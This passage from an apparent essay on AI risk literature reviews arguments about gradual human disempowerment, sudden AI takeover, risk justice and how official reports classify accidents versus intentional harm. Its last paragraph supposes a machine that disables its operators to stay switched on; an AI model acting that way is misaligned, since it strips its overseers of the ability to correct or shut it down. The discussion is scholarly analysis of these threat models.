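In this account, a fraudster may intend one harm, a programmer may cause another by mistake, and a third may be the normal result of selling a popular product. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the collapse as a whole was an error or an attack.

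The hardest claim to establish is that the collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from plagues, invasions and revolutions, and many of the harms Kasirzadeh describes would weaken some countries much more than others. Unless recovery is impossible everywhere, the result is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Still, Kasirzadeh gives a good reason not to treat the two literatures as rivals. If everyday harms weaken the institutions that would have to respond to a dangerous AI, reducing those harms also helps protect against a sudden takeover.

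### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires neither a sudden shock nor a scheming machine. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People have influence through their votes and purchases, but also because others need their labour.

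When the paper appeared, workers in the United States had received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumers accounted for about 70% of spending. Companies made what people wanted because people had wages to spend. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, workers will by default stop receiving most of the money, and companies will have less reason to serve them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens. In culture, machines may increasingly make art, tell stories and provide companionship.

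Each step may make sense for whoever takes it. A company that requires human approval for every decision will lose business to one that does not. Students will not spend years learning a skill they expect a machine to have by the time they graduate, and employers then become more dependent on machines.

In the mildest outcome, people live comfortably in a rich economy they no longer direct. In the worst, machines outbid them for land and energy, and they cannot afford to eat. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction, and that making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough to prevent it. Unlike the broom in Goethe's ballad, which floods the house, these machines do their work so well that people are gradually no longer needed.

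Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because the pressures behind it reinforce one another. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but the companies that profit from replacing workers would have more and more money to influence both the law and the voters.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this unconvincing on sociological grounds, because both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. Historically, people have resisted technologies that threatened them, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity,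 before the technology arrives. Merton had made a similar point about predictions that change what they predict.

The objection makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but the upheaval could itself be violent. It is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and give reasons to think it would fail. Another doubt about their argument is that the power most people lose might pass to a few rich owners instead of to the machines, which would be a more familiar kind of disaster. A further doubt is that if AI systems really did what people wanted, people could ask them for help in designing taxes, laws and treaties to escape the trap, though they might not ask while they still had enough power to act on the answer.

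### Who makes the risk, and who judges it?

Jones (2023) argues in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* that some people produce much more of the danger than others, and that the people who suffer from it are often not those who produce it. Warnings about what "humanity" is doing to itself obscure this by suggesting that everybody is equally responsible. Between 1751 and 2017, the United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions, while Africa, South America and India produced about 3% each. From 1990 to 2015, the richest tenth of the world's people produced 52% of emissions and the poorest half produced 7%, so an average member of the richest tenth emitted about 37 times as much as an average member of the poorest half. Poorer countries are also generally more vulnerable to the effects of climate change.

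Remedies can also be unfair. Jones cites dams that displaced people who were already poor, and fuel made from crops, which raised the price of food. Her point is partly practical, since countries are unlikely to accept a climate treaty they consider unjust. She presents this as an addition to work on error and terror, and acknowledges that the field had already begun to study institutions and systems.

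Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise the field's values more broadly. They call its dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs: that people should use technology to become more than human, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that the far future matters most. They point out that under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief.

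They argue that such values affect practical advice. Someone who thinks humanity must eventually build superintelligent AI will recommend research to make it safe, while someone without that belief may prefer not to build it. They also consider Bostrom's proposal for surveillance dangerous, because an authoritarian government could take over the system. In their view, it is a mistake to ask whether each hazard could kill everyone by itself, because disasters interact. They want researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from which futures are worth having, and to let a much wider public decide which risks to take.

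Yuval Noah Harari makes a similar complaint about the fable itself in *Nexus* (2024). Goethe's ballad tells of one young man who gains enormous power and misuses it, so the fault seems to lie in his character. Harari replies that human power always comes from large numbers of people cooperating, since no apprentice could build a nuclear arsenal or a data centre alone. He thinks the way people build such large networks makes them likely to use their power unwisely, even when the individual members are reasonable. If so, telling people to be less arrogant than the apprentice won't help much.

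Researchers in the field reply that people need not share Bostrom's view of the far future to think extinction would be terrible, and Cremer and Kemp agree that people with very different values could accept this. They also say that being unpopular does not make a moral theory false. Toby Ord tried to make the definition of existential risk more neutral by referring to humanity's "long-term potential" and leaving later generations to decide what that should be. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can identify threats to this potential without some idea of what it is. Bostrom avoided part of the problem in his 2019 paper by defining devastation in terms of deaths and lost output, which almost everybody would want to prevent.

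Harari's point can also be taken too far. Uber was a large company, but engineers in a single unit turned off the brake. Small groups still make some of the decisions in large networks, and changing what those people do is often easier than reforming the world economy. The critics are most persuasive about remedies, because surveillance, treaties and bans all affect people who had no part in choosing them. They have less to say about which danger is the largest, and a fairer way of deciding would not by itself establish whether a new germ is more likely to escape or to be stolen.

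### How official lists treat intent

By 2026, the division into accident, misuse and structure was close to the official one. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by an expert panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. The report lists loss of control under malfunctions, together with ordinary unreliability, although a system that resisted its operators would be a very unusual malfunction.

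The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024, classifies each risk by intent. Its first version collected 777 entries from 43 existing classifications. About 35% described intentional harm, 37% described unintentional harm, and the rest were unclear or fitted neither description.

The database records how often writers mention a risk, not how likely it is or how many people it would kill, so its counts can't show whether accidents and attacks are equally dangerous. Suppose a list has nine entries for different kinds of online fraud and one for an accidental catastrophe that kills everybody. Nine-tenths of the entries describe intentional harm, though the single accident could matter far more than all the fraud. If another writer combined the frauds into one entry, the intentional share would fall to half, but the risks would be the same. Writers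 also copy from one another, and they may write more about a danger because it is in the news or because someone will pay for the research.

A further problem is that the repository applies the word "intentional" to AI systems as well as to people, and counts harm as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. A machine that disabled its operators in order to stay switched on could therefore count as causing intentional harm, even if none of its builders intended it. The International AI Safety Report would classify the same event as a malfunction.
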